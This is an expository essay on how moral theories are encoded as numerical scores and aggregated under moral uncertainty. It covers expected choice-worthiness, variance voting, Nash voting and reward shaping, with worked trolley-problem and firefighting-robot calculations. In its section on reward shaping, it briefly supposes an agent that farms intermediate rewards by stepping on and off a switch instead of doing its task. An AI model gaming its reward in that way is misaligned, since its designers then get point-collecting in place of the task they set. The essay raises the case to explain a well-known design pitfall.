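# How the encoding of moral theories shapes the verdict when they are aggregated

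## From moral theories to numbers to a verdict

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about right and wrong that remains even when a person knows all the relevant facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20, enough for a pleasant restaurant meal or for four treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows this but does not know whether she must give the money away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and further research on bed nets would not settle that.

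Alice still has to decide what to do with the money. One way is to give each rival moral theory a probability, work out how every option fares under each theory, and combine the results. Philosophers developed this approach, and Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) applied it to machine learning in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They argued that an autonomous system may have to act ethically while people still disagree about which ethical theory is right.

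Some philosophers reject the enterprise because they accept externalism, the view that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth and not on her beliefs about it (Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill 2024, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Elizabeth Harman, who defends externalism, argues that if moral beliefs affected what a person ought to do, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, but she thinks it does not. MacAskill and colleagues answer with cases like that of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She leans towards the view that animal welfare has no moral weight, but finds the contrary view plausible too. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake, and only a standard that takes account of Jane's doubts can explain why.

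Combining theories in this way requires first expressing each one as numbers attached to options. Moral theories are stated in words, which usually fit more than one set of numbers. The choices made in turning a theory into numbers are its encoding, and they can determine much of the verdict before any rule for combining theories is applied.

### The steps in order

To reach a verdict, one chooses the moral theories, encodes each as scores, assigns each theory a probability, applies a rule to combine the scores, and picks the option with the highest total.

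The usual test pair is two families of moral theories, utilitarianism and deontology. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one whose consequences do the most for well-being, with everyone counting equally. A utilitarian would lie to save a life. Deontologists judge acts by duties and prohibitions that apply even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome, and a strict deontologist might refuse to lie whatever the consequences. The two also tend to disagree about harm that an agent merely allows. Many deontologists think it is worse to punch a stranger than to stand by while somebody else does, while utilitarians often see no difference.

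Encoding gives each option a score on each theory. The score, written $W_i(a)$ for option $a$ on theory $i$, measures choice-worthiness, which MacAskill and colleagues define as the strength of the reasons for choosing the option. A higher score means a better option. On an ordinal theory, the scores only rank the options. On a cardinal theory, the sizes of the gaps between scores are also meaningful, so the scores can show that one option is slightly better than a second and far better than a third.

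Ecoffet and Lehman use only cardinal scores. They rely on the standard result that such scores can represent a theory's preferences if those preferences meet certain consistency conditions (the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which govern choices between gambles). Other researchers doubt that one format suits every theory. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, describe a method that assigns numerical values to outcomes for utilitarianism but represents deontology by duties that an action either violates or does not. They also point out that numerical scores imply exact trade-offs. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries weigh exactly as much as one death, which few people believe.

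Each theory then receives a credence, the probability that it is correct. The credences add up to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a system's designer might base them on personal belief or on a survey of the people affected. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) interpret them mainly as population shares, so if half of a society favours a deontological evaluation, deontology gets 0.5.

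### Rules for combining the scores

An aggregation rule takes the scores and the credences and returns a verdict. The simplest rule, My Favorite Theory, follows the theory with the highest credence and ignores the rest. It uses only each theory's top choice, so it doesn't account for how much better or worse one act is than another. Suppose that an act is slightly better than the alternative on a theory with 51% credence and gravely wrong on a theory with 49%. My Favorite Theory recommends the act, which most writers consider reckless.

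The Borda count uses each theory's whole ranking. An option earns a point for every option below it and loses a point for every option above it, and the rule weights these points by credence:

$$B(a)=\sum_i C_i\,\big(\text{options below } a \text{ on theory } i-\text{options above } a \text{ on theory } i\big)$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the rule for ordinal theories and illustrate it with a judge who is nearly sure that a murder defendant is innocent, while a crowd outside threatens to riot if he goes free. The judge can convict, order a retrial or acquit. She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks the options in that order, 34% in a common-sense view that ranks retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31% in a deontological theory that ranks acquittal first, then retrial, then conviction. Under My Favorite Theory,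 she would convict a man she is nearly sure is innocent, because utilitarianism has the highest credence. A simpler version of the Borda count, which counts only the options ranked below each option, gives conviction 70 points, acquittal 96 and retrial 134, so retrial wins because every theory ranks it first or second.

Rankings throw away the size of the gaps, however. Where cardinal scores exist and one theory's units can be compared with another's, MacAskill and colleagues favour maximizing expected choice-worthiness, which picks the option with the highest credence-weighted sum:

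$$EC(a)=\sum_i C_i\,W_i(a)$$

They defend it by analogy with uncertainty about facts. The standard way to handle that uncertainty is expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. No one proposes separate decision theories for uncertainty about biology, history and mathematics, so it would be arbitrary, they argue, to make an exception for morality. But the formula requires points on one theory's scale to be comparable with points on another's, and it is unclear what could fix the conversion rate between, say, a count of deaths and the breach of a prohibition on killing.

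Variance voting is the proposal of MacAskill and colleagues for theories without a common unit. It normalizes the scores first, meaning that it rescales each theory's scores so that the mere size of the numbers gives the theory no extra influence:

$$V(a)=\sum_i C_i\,\frac{W_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The mean $\mu_i$ is the average of theory $i$'s scores over the options. The standard deviation $\sigma_i$ measures their spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The aim is to give each theory "equal say" apart from its credence. A theory that scores every option the same has no effect on the outcome, and a theory's influence grows as its scores spread out, so equal influence requires equal spread. If all of a theory's scores are the same, $\sigma_i$ is zero, and the rule leaves the scores unchanged to avoid dividing by zero. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed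 equalizing the distance between the scores of each theory's best and worst options instead. MacAskill and colleagues object that this ignores how the options in between are distributed.

Ecoffet and Lehman also propose Nash voting, a rule in which the votes need not match the scores. They train a separate voting program for each theory and give every program the same starting budget. At each step, a program casts a vote of any size for or against each action, and the size of each vote is deducted from its budget. The system multiplies each vote by the credence in its theory, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to use its budget to get the most choice-worthiness for its own theory, given how the others use theirs. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

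Lehman and Ecoffet's talk slides for *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* work through a single round of voting. One program, with a budget of 3.5 and a credence of 20%, votes +1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching a trolley, which uses 3 of its budget. A second program, with a budget of 2.1 and a credence of 80%, votes −0.5 for doing nothing and +1 for switching, which uses 1.5. Weighted by credence, the votes total −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches. The programs start the next round with 0.5 and 0.6 left in their budgets.

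### Scores that add up over time

So far each option has had one score. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, an agent makes many choices in sequence. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in a new state $s'$, and a reward function returns a number for that step. The agent learns to maximize the total reward over all the steps, because an action that brings no reward now may lead to larger rewards later.

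Ecoffet and Lehman keep this arrangement but put a choice-worthiness function $W_i(s,a,s')$ for each theory in the place of the single reward function. The swap works because the two functions have the same form: both take a step and return a number. For an agent certain of theory $i$, the best policy (the rule by which it picks actions) would be the one that maximizes summed choice-worthiness, just as an ordinary agent maximizes summed reward. The expected sum for theory $i$, starting from action $a$ in state $s$, is

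$$Q_i(s,a)=\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_i^{\,t}\,W_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

$\mathbf{E}$ denotes the average over chance outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma_i$, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a score once for each step it lies in the future. All actions after the first come from the agent's actual policy, which is a compromise between the theories. $Q_i$ is therefore the value of an action according to theory $i$ when the agent will keep compromising afterwards, not the value it would have if the agent followed theory $i$ alone from then on.

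Maximizing expected choice-worthiness requires no new method in this setting, because the credence-weighted sum of the $W_i$ can serve as an ordinary reward. For variance voting, Ecoffet and Lehman normalize $Q_i$ instead of $W_i$ and average the variance over the states the agent encounters. $Q_i$ and $W_i$ are equal when the agent makes only one choice and the whole effect of that choice is immediate.

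### A trolley case with three options

Ecoffet and Lehman tested their rules on versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes at another person's expense. Their agents move about a small grid while the trolley advances one square at a time. In the version that they call the double trolley problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley and harms him. It can switch the trolley to a side track where two people stand. Or it can do nothing, and the trolley hits $X$ people on the main track. They gave the options these scores:

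| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Switch the trolley onto two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing; the trolley hits $X$ people | −$X$ | 0 |

The utilitarian column counts the people harmed. The deontological column gives no penalty for doing nothing, because it counts only harm that the agent causes. It also penalizes pushing more than switching, in keeping with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.

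Ecoffet and Lehman varied $X$ from 1 to 10 and mapped the agent's choice across 300 values of $X$ and 300 divisions of credence. The example below uses one point on that map, $X=5$ with 55% credence in utilitarianism and 45% in deontology. The calculations apply the published formulas to the published scores, but the results are not figures from their paper.

Expected choice-worthiness takes one line per option:

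- Push: 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−4) = −2.35
- Switch: 0.55 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) = −1.55
- Do nothing: 0.55 × (−5) + 0.45 × 0 = −2.75

The switch wins, with the push second.

For variance voting, begin with the utilitarian scores of −1, −2 and −5. Their mean is −2.67, so the distances from the mean are 1.67, 0.67 and −2.33. The squares of these average 2.89, whose square root, the standard deviation, is 1.70. The deontological scores of −4, −1 and 0 have a mean of −1.67 and, as it happens, the same standard deviation. Dividing the distances by 1.70 and weighting by credence gives:

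| Option | Utilitarianism, normalized | Deontology, normalized | Credence-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.08 |
| Switch | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.31 |

The switch wins again, and the other two stay in the same order. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the two theories' scores have equal spreads at $X=5$. Adding 1 to each utilitarian score gives 0, −1 and −4, which is the deontological list in reverse. Variance voting therefore divides both theories' scores by the same number and cannot change the order that expected choice-worthiness produced. At another value of $X$ the spreads would differ.

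The verdict does have some room in it. With these scores the switch stays ahead on both rules for any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 75%. Above that range the agent pushes the man, and below it the agent does nothing. This fits what Ecoffet and Lehman found when they trained agents with variance voting, which chose the switch as long as the two credences were fairly close. (My Favorite Theory, the Borda count and Nash voting would all push the man at 55/45.)

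### Decisions that came before the arithmetic

Work on aggregation often takes the scores as given. Szabo and Modgil state that they do not consider how the exact values come about. Their main example is a firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. They assume scores of 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient on utilitarianism, and 0 for the insulin and 3 for the patient on deontology. At their starting credences of 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, expected choice-worthiness favours the patient by 1.2 to 0.6. If the patient scored 1 instead of 3 on deontology, the insulin would win by 0.6 to 0.4. They later adjust the credences for the robot's limited computing power, and with the adjusted credences the patient comes first under either score. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, traces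 several known problems with expected choice-worthiness, including the difficulty of comparing theories, to the way values are attached to options. Makins would have agents ask how much they desire an option on the supposition that a theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it.

In the trolley case, someone had to settle all of the following before either formula could run:

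- which theories to include, and how finely to divide them (one utilitarianism and one deontology, though each name covers many variants);
- how much credence each theory gets;
- which options to list;
- that a utilitarian score is a head count, with one point per person whatever the injury and however long the person would otherwise have lived;
- that the five people on the main track count for nothing in the deontological score of an agent who lets the trolley run;
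- that pushing one man is four times as bad, on deontology, as switching the trolley onto two people;
- that the deontological penalty for switching ignores numbers, since two people on the side track cost 1 point, exactly what a single bystander costs in Ecoffet and Lehman's simpler trolley problem;
- that the deontological figures are cardinal at all, and not just a ranking of three options;
- that all the harm arrives in one step, so that nothing needs discounting or adding up;
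- for expected choice-worthiness, that one deontological point weighs as much as one person harmed;
- for variance voting, that these three options are the right set over which to measure each theory's spread.

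## What rescaling can cancel and what it cannot

Some of these decisions may turn out not to matter. Normalization exists to remove differences between numerical versions of a theory that carry no moral meaning. If it removed every difference between them, the encoder's choices would be harmless. The argument that some differences survive has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every aggregation rule takes scores, or at least rankings, as its input.
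2. A moral theory stated in words fits many different score functions.
3. Normalization removes only some of the differences between those functions.
4. The differences that remain can change the verdict.
5. The encoding therefore settles part of the verdict before normalization begins.

Parts of this argument appear in work on moral uncertainty, reinforcement learning and game theory, but no published source seems to put them together.

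The conclusion can be read weakly, to mean that re-encoding a theory can change the verdict a given rule returns, or strongly, to mean that the encoding fixes the verdict under every reasonable rule. The strong reading is false in general. In the double trolley problem, two of the five rules selected switching the trolley and the other three selected pushing the man, all from the same encoding, so the verdict depended on the rule. The conclusion needs only the weak reading, and most of what follows concerns it.

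### From words to scores

My Favorite Theory and the Borda count need only a ranking, but someone still has to encode each theory as one, for example by deciding that deontology places switching above pushing. Szabo and Modgil object that research on moral uncertainty represents theories too "thinly", as utility functions or preference orderings, and leaves out how and why a theory supports its judgments. They propose dialogues in which people and AI systems exchange arguments. But these dialogues are partly meant to help people assign values to actions, so the aggregation rule would still receive scores.

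The word "wrong" is the clearest example of how words underdetermine the scores. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that good and bad come in degrees, while right and wrong do not. A reward function has to give a wrong act a particular negative number, but the judgment that the act is wrong does not determine which number. They also observe that researchers who use reinforcement learning to build moral agents treat moral good and evil as further goals to write into a reward function, and that the proposals based on this idea differ widely.

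How much freedom the encoder has depends on how much the theory itself settles. MacAskill and colleagues set out which changes of numbers leave a theory as it was:

- If a theory only ranks options, any change that keeps the order is harmless. The scores −4, −1, 0 and the scores −4, −3, 0 represent the same ranking.
- If a theory also fixes how large the gaps between options are relative to one another, it has an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. One may then multiply all its scores by a positive number $k$ and add a constant $c$, but nothing else.
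- If a theory also has a meaningful zero, it has a ratio scale, and one may only multiply.

An encoder who starts from a complete interval-scale theory therefore chooses only two numbers, $k$ and $c$, and has far less freedom than one who starts from "both are wrong, and pushing is worse."

### The boosted-deontology experiment

Ecoffet and Lehman tested what happens when the encoder changes only $k$. They used the classic trolley problem, in which the agent either switches the trolley onto one bystander or lets it hit $X$ people:

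| Theory | Switch the trolley onto one bystander | Do nothing; the trolley hits $X$ people |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −$X$ |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Boosted deontology | −10 | 0 |

The boosted version multiplies deontology's scores by ten. Ecoffet and Lehman regard the two versions as the same preferences in different units. They think there is no fact about which version is more correct, because utilitarianism and deontology measure different things. When they trained agents to maximize expected choice-worthiness, the agents' choices differed markedly between the two versions. With variance voting, the choices were the same for both.

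The formula for expected choice-worthiness explains the first result. If $p$ is the size of the penalty for switching, the agent switches when

$$C_U\,(X-1) > C_D\,p$$

where $C_U$ and $C_D$ are the credences in utilitarianism and deontology. With five people on the track and a penalty of 1, the agent switches as soon as its credence in utilitarianism passes 20%. With a penalty of 10, it needs more than 71%. An agent with 55% credence in utilitarianism would switch in the first case and do nothing in the second, although its moral views are, on Ecoffet and Lehman's account, identical.

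Variance voting avoids this because the mean and the standard deviation change along with the scores. Replace $W_i$ by $W_i' = kW_i + c$, with $k>0$. Then

$$\mu_i' = k\mu_i + c, \qquad \sigma_i' = k\sigma_i$$

$$\frac{W_i'(a)-\mu_i'}{\sigma_i'}=\frac{k\,(W_i(a)-\mu_i)}{k\,\sigma_i}=\frac{W_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The normalized scores are the same as before, so the verdict is too. The proof also covers Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents, which average the variance over many states, because multiplying every score by $k$ multiplies that average by $k^2$.

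To avoid dividing by zero, their program adds a millionth to each theory's variance. This makes no practical difference for penalties of 1 and 10. But if someone encoded the penalty for switching as 0.001, the added amount would be larger than the variance, and deontology's vote would shrink by more than half.

The experiment clearly shows that expected choice-worthiness is sensitive to units, which is what Ecoffet and Lehman designed it to show. It does not test how variance voting handles other re-encodings. Deontology's scores in the classic problem contain only one gap, between switching and doing nothing, so any two versions that penalize switching differ only by a multiple and a constant, which variance voting always cancels.

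### What survives with three options

A third option adds a second gap, and the ratio between the two gaps is out of reach of any rescaling:

$$\frac{W_i'(a)-W_i'(b)}{W_i'(b)-W_i'(c)}=\frac{k\,(W_i(a)-W_i(b))}{k\,(W_i(b)-W_i(c))}=\frac{W_i(a)-W_i(b)}{W_i(b)-W_i(c)}$$

In the double trolley problem, deontology's scores are −4 for pushing, −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing. The gap between pushing and switching is therefore three times the gap between switching and doing nothing, and multiplying all three scores by 10 doesn't change that ratio.

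The same limit applies to the main rivals of variance voting. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, compare six ways of putting theories on a common scale. They equalize, across theories, one of the following:

- the variance;
- the range from best to worst option;
- the distance from the mean to the best option;
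- the distance from the worst option to the mean;
- the average distance from the median option;
- the average distance between any two options.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance because it follows from the most natural ways of making "equal say" precise. But all six methods divide a theory's scores by a single number, so none of them can change the ratio between two gaps in those scores.

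That ratio can decide the case. Suppose deontology's ranking in the double trolley problem stays the same, but the penalty for switching is set at 3 instead of 1, which gives scores of −4, −3 and 0. The credences stay at 55% and 45%, with five people on the main track. The results below come from applying the published methods to the trolley scores, with the spread measured over these three options, and do not appear in either paper. Switching wins under all six methods with the original scores but under none with the new ones. With the new scores, pushing the man wins under five methods, and doing nothing wins under the method that equalizes the distance from the worst option to the mean.

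Under variance voting, the new totals are 0.10 for pushing, 0.04 for switching and −0.14 for doing nothing. The standard deviation of deontology's scores is 1.70 both before and after the change, so deontology has as much influence as before, although its score for the compromise option has changed.

A defender of normalization can reply that −4, −1, 0 and −4, −3, 0 are two different theories, and that no rule should treat them alike. This is correct for a theory with complete preferences between gambles. On the original scores, switching for certain is as bad as a gamble with a one-in-four chance of pushing and a three-in-four chance of doing nothing. On the new scores, the gamble is as bad as switching only if the chance of pushing is three in four. A theory that ranked such gambles against switching would therefore rule out at least one of the encodings.

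Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a similar result for decisions spread over time. Preferences between gambles over whole courses of events determine a reward function except for a positive scaling factor, the rewards for steps that can never occur, and an adjustment called potential shaping, which the next part explains. But the doctrine of double effect, which motivates the ranking here, does not specify a probability at which a risk of pushing becomes as bad as switching, so both encodings are consistent with its wording until someone adds one.

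### Nash voting

Nash voting has no normalization step, but equal budgets have the same effect. Multiplying all of a theory's totals by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change its program's best votes.

Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, considers transformations that act on each player's payoffs separately, outcome by outcome, and proves that only two kinds of change preserve the Nash equilibria of every game: multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, and adding amounts that depend only on what the other players do. The theorem covers games with finitely many strategies, whereas votes can take any size, so it suggests but does not prove that stretching payoffs unevenly can change the outcome of Nash voting.

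Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments also show that the relative sizes of a theory's gaps can affect Nash voting when a budget has to last, although the overall scale never does. In a single classic trolley problem, the number of people on the track had no effect on the result. Each program used its whole budget of votes on its favoured action, and the theory with the higher credence won. When agents instead faced two trolley problems in a row on one budget, they did not know during the first how many people the second would involve. The programs could now gain by saving votes when little was at stake, and the choice in the first problem came to depend partly on the number of people.

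The table below shows how re-encoding one theory while leaving the others alone affects the verdict. "Same" means the verdict cannot change, and "can change" means it does in some cases.

| Re-encoding of one theory | My Favorite Theory and Borda count | Expected choice-worthiness | Variance voting | Nash voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all its scores by a positive constant | Same | Can change | Same | Same |
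| Add a constant to its total score for every option | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Stretch its total scores unevenly but keep their order | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Change a penalty ratio | Same unless the ranking changes | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Change which harms count | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Add potential-based shaping | Same | Same | Same | Same |
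| Move a charge between chance outcomes, keeping its average | Same | Same | Same | Same |

For Nash voting, "same" means the same set of equilibria. A game can have several equilibria, and training may not settle on any of them. Ecoffet and Lehman often found it hard to reach a stable one.

### Scores spread over several steps

The last two rows of the table apply to agents that collect scores step by step. Designers of such agents often add small intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. The agent may then learn to collect the extra rewards instead of doing the task. If an agent earned a point whenever it stepped onto the switch and lost nothing when it stepped off, it could gain points without limit by stepping back and forth.

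Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. One assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$, with zero for states in which the episode has ended. The agent then receives the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves:

$$W_i'(s,a,s') = W_i(s,a,s') + \gamma_i\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

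Over a sequence of steps, the potential added on entering each state cancels against the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state is left:

$$Q_i'(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

Skalse and colleagues explain that this holds for any fixed policy. The shift depends on the state but not the action, so it changes the value of every action in that state by the same amount. Expected choice-worthiness compares actions within a state, and variance voting subtracts the average over those actions, so neither verdict changes. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policies. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended the preservation result to games in which several players with different goals act over many steps, the kind of game Nash voting creates.

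Shaping can show that the timing of a penalty doesn't affect the verdict, even though it may look like a moral question. Suppose that deontology gives the agent a penalty of 1 point for harming a bystander. The penalty could apply when the trolley turns onto the side track or a step later, when it hits the bystander. Give a potential of −1 to the states in between and 0 to all others. Without discounting, as in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, shaping then adds −1 when the trolley turns and +1 when it hits, which moves the whole penalty from the impact to the turn. The two encodings therefore differ only by shaping, and every rule in the table gives the same verdict for both. Shaping cannot reproduce the effect of a constant added at every step, because longer episodes collect the constant more often.

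The way a theory's encoding handles chance outcomes can also vary without affecting aggregation. Suppose that a reckless driver hits someone one time in ten. One encoding deducts 1 point for driving recklessly, whatever happens. Another deducts 10 points if the driver hits someone and nothing otherwise. Philosophers disagree about moral luck, the question of whether a driver who hits someone is more to blame than an equally reckless driver who does not. That disagreement makes no difference to aggregation here, because the average penalty is 1 point under both encodings, and Skalse and colleagues prove that expected totals do not change as long as such averages stay the same.

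However, this equivalence depends on the odds. On a road where reckless drivers hit someone three times in ten, the penalty is still 1 point under the first encoding but averages 3 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions equivalent in one environment can differ by any amount in another, for every action whose outcomes have different odds there. A designer who compares two encodings in a simulator may therefore find no difference until the agent is working in a different environment.

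### When the encoding alone decides

The strong claim does hold in one kind of case. Under the Pareto property, as Ecoffet and Lehman define it, an agent should not choose an action if there is another that every theory prefers. Suppose that every theory, as encoded, ranks the same option first. This would happen in the classic trolley problem with several people on the track if deontology penalized the agent for allowing harm as well as for causing it. Any rule with the Pareto property that returns a verdict must then choose that option, whatever the credences. Switching between such rules therefore makes no difference, and only a different encoding can change the verdict.

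Most of the rules discussed here have the property. My Favorite Theory follows a theory that ranks the option first. Under the Borda count, an option that beats another on every theory has more options below it and fewer above it. Expected choice-worthiness adds up advantages that all favor the same option, and variance voting does the same after dividing each advantage by a positive number.

Nash voting is the exception. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that it lacks the Pareto property but give no proof. A simple case supports them. Suppose that three theories have equal credence and all prefer A to B, but all three programs spend their whole budgets voting for B. The other two programs would outvote any one that changed its vote, so none has a reason to change. The votes are in equilibrium and the agent does B. This cannot happen in a single decision with two theories of unequal credence, because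 the program with the higher credence can always secure the option it prefers.

Szabo and Modgil describe another way for unanimity to fail. In their framework, the credence in a theory can differ from one action to the next, because a robot with little computing power may be able to apply a theory reliably to one action but not to another. They return to the firefighting robot that must choose between insulin and a patient, this time with two forms of utilitarianism that both rank the insulin higher. Under act utilitarianism, which requires calculating consequences directly, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0. Under two-level utilitarianism, which uses moral rules where it has them and calculation only where it does not, the insulin scores 4 and the patient 3.

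After Szabo and Modgil adjust for limited computing power, act utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 for the insulin but only about 0.13 for the patient. Two-level utilitarianism has the remaining 0.4 and 0.87. Expected choice-worthiness then gives

- Insulin: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2
- Patient: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

The robot saves the patient, even though both theories rank another action higher. Szabo and Modgil accept this result. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and conclude that ordinary aggregation leaves out the context in which an agent acts.

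The reversal also depends on where the encoder sets zero, which is arbitrary on an interval scale. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, the insulin gets 1 and the patient 0. The theory is the same, but the insulin now wins by 1 to 0. Adding a constant to a theory's scores is harmless only when the theory has the same credence for every action. Otherwise the constant is weighted differently for different actions, and it can change which room the robot enters.

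## Penalty sizes and absolute prohibitions

Anyone who turns deontology into numbers has to choose the overall scale of its penalties and the ratios between them. Ecoffet and Lehman's deontology scores for the double trolley problem are −4 for pushing, −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing. Multiplying all three by ten changes only their scale, while changing the −4 alone to −40 changes the ratio. The distinction matters most for absolute prohibitions, because the obvious way to keep a reward-maximizing agent from ever doing something is to attach a very large penalty to that action.

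The trolley thresholds below are calculated from the published formulas and scores and do not appear in Ecoffet and Lehman's paper. Every case has five people on the main track and, unless stated otherwise, credences of 55% in utilitarianism and 45% in deontology.

### Multiplying every penalty

Multiply deontology's scores by a positive number $k$, so that they become $-4k$, $-k$ and 0. The expected choice-worthiness of each option is then:

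- Push: $-0.55-1.8k$
- Switch: $-1.1-0.45k$
- Do nothing: $-2.75$

The agent pushes the man when $k$ is below about 0.41, switches the trolley when $k$ is between 0.41 and about 3.67, and does nothing at any higher value. The published scores ($k=1$) fall in the middle range. If the two penalties were 40 and 10 instead of 4 and 1 ($k=10$), the agent would do nothing. Variance voting cancels $k$, so under that method the agent switches the trolley whatever the value of $k$.

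Expected choice-worthiness multiplies deontology's scores by the scale factor $k$ and by the credence in deontology, and only the product affects the verdict. Multiplying the scores by $k$ therefore has the same effect as multiplying the odds on deontology by $k$. At $k=10$, an agent with 45% credence in deontology behaves as though its credence were 89%. A designer could survey thousands of people to set the credences and then override them by choosing the scale carelessly.

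### Changing one penalty relative to another

Now keep the penalty for switching at 1 and let the penalty for pushing be $p$. Under expected choice-worthiness, the agent pushes when $p$ is below about 2.2 and switches at every larger value. Under variance voting, the push beats the switch when

$$\frac{0.55}{1.70}>\frac{0.45\,(p-1)}{\sigma_D},\qquad \sigma_D=\frac{1}{3}\sqrt{2\,(p^2-p+1)}$$

The left side is the push's advantage over the switch under utilitarianism, after normalization and weighting by credence. The right side is the push's disadvantage under deontology, where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of deontology's scores. The two sides are equal when $p$ is about 1.43. The agent pushes the man if $p$ is below that value and switches if it is above.

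Suppose two deontologists agree that pushing is worse than switching, but one thinks it is 20% worse and the other thinks it is four times as bad. Variance voting favors pushing the man if the first deontologist's penalties are used, and switching if the second's are used.

Adjusting the credences cannot always make up for such a difference. If $p$ is below 4/3, no pair of credences makes switching win. Consider a gamble with a three-in-four chance of pushing and a one-in-four chance of doing nothing. The gamble averages −2 under utilitarianism, the same as switching, and $-0.75p$ under deontology, which is better than switching's −1 whenever $p$ is below 4/3. Any weighted sum that gives deontology some weight therefore ranks the gamble above switching. A gamble can't score higher than both of its possible outcomes, so either pushing or doing nothing must also beat switching. The argument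 applies to expected choice-worthiness, variance voting and every other rule that rescales each theory's scores and adds them up.

An agent certain of deontology behaves identically under all these encodings. Doing nothing scores 0 and everything else scores less, so the agent does nothing for every positive $k$ and $p$. Even without that option, the agent would switch for every $p$ above 1. A designer who tested only the deontological agent on this problem would find nothing wrong with any of the encodings, but they could still lead to different verdicts once utilitarianism was included. To distinguish between values of $p$, the designer would have to test the agent on choices between gambles.

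Some very large changes in a penalty don't affect the verdict. Raising the penalty for pushing from 4 to 4,000 leaves the verdict the same under both rules, although raising it from 1.4 to 1.5 changes the verdict under variance voting. The larger increase lowers the expected choice-worthiness of the push from −2.35 to about −1,801, but the switch already wins under both rules when the penalty is 4.

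That holds at credences of 55% and 45%. At other credences the larger penalty changes the verdict, and its effect differs between the two rules. The table gives the credences in utilitarianism at which the agent switches the trolley.

| Penalty for pushing | Expected choice-worthiness | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | never | never |
| 4 | 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% |
| 40 | 25% to 97.5% | 3% to 78% |
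| 4,000 | 25% to 99.975% | 0.03% to 78% |

In the last three rows, the agent does nothing below the range and, above it, pushes the man. At a penalty of 1.2, the agent goes directly from doing nothing to pushing him at 23% under expected choice-worthiness and at 49% under variance voting.

### Prohibitions under expected choice-worthiness

A strict deontologist may hold that nobody should ever push the man, whatever happens if they don't. A reward function requires a number, so suppose the encoder assigns pushing him a reward of −4,000.

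Under expected choice-worthiness, the push ranks below the switch when the credence in deontology exceeds $1/p$, where $p$ is the penalty. This threshold is 25% for a penalty of 4 and 0.025% for a penalty of 4,000, so a theory that the agent considers almost certainly false can determine whether it may push. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate it with a firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway, which has time to attend to only one of two rooms. A collapsed person lies in the burning room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, but its door is closed and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are at home. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people. Deontology, as Szabo and colleagues describe it, imposes an absolute obligation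 to save the person in plain and immediate danger. They assign these scores:

| Option | Utilitarianism (99% credence) | Deontology (1% credence) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although nearly all of its credence is in a theory that favours the left.

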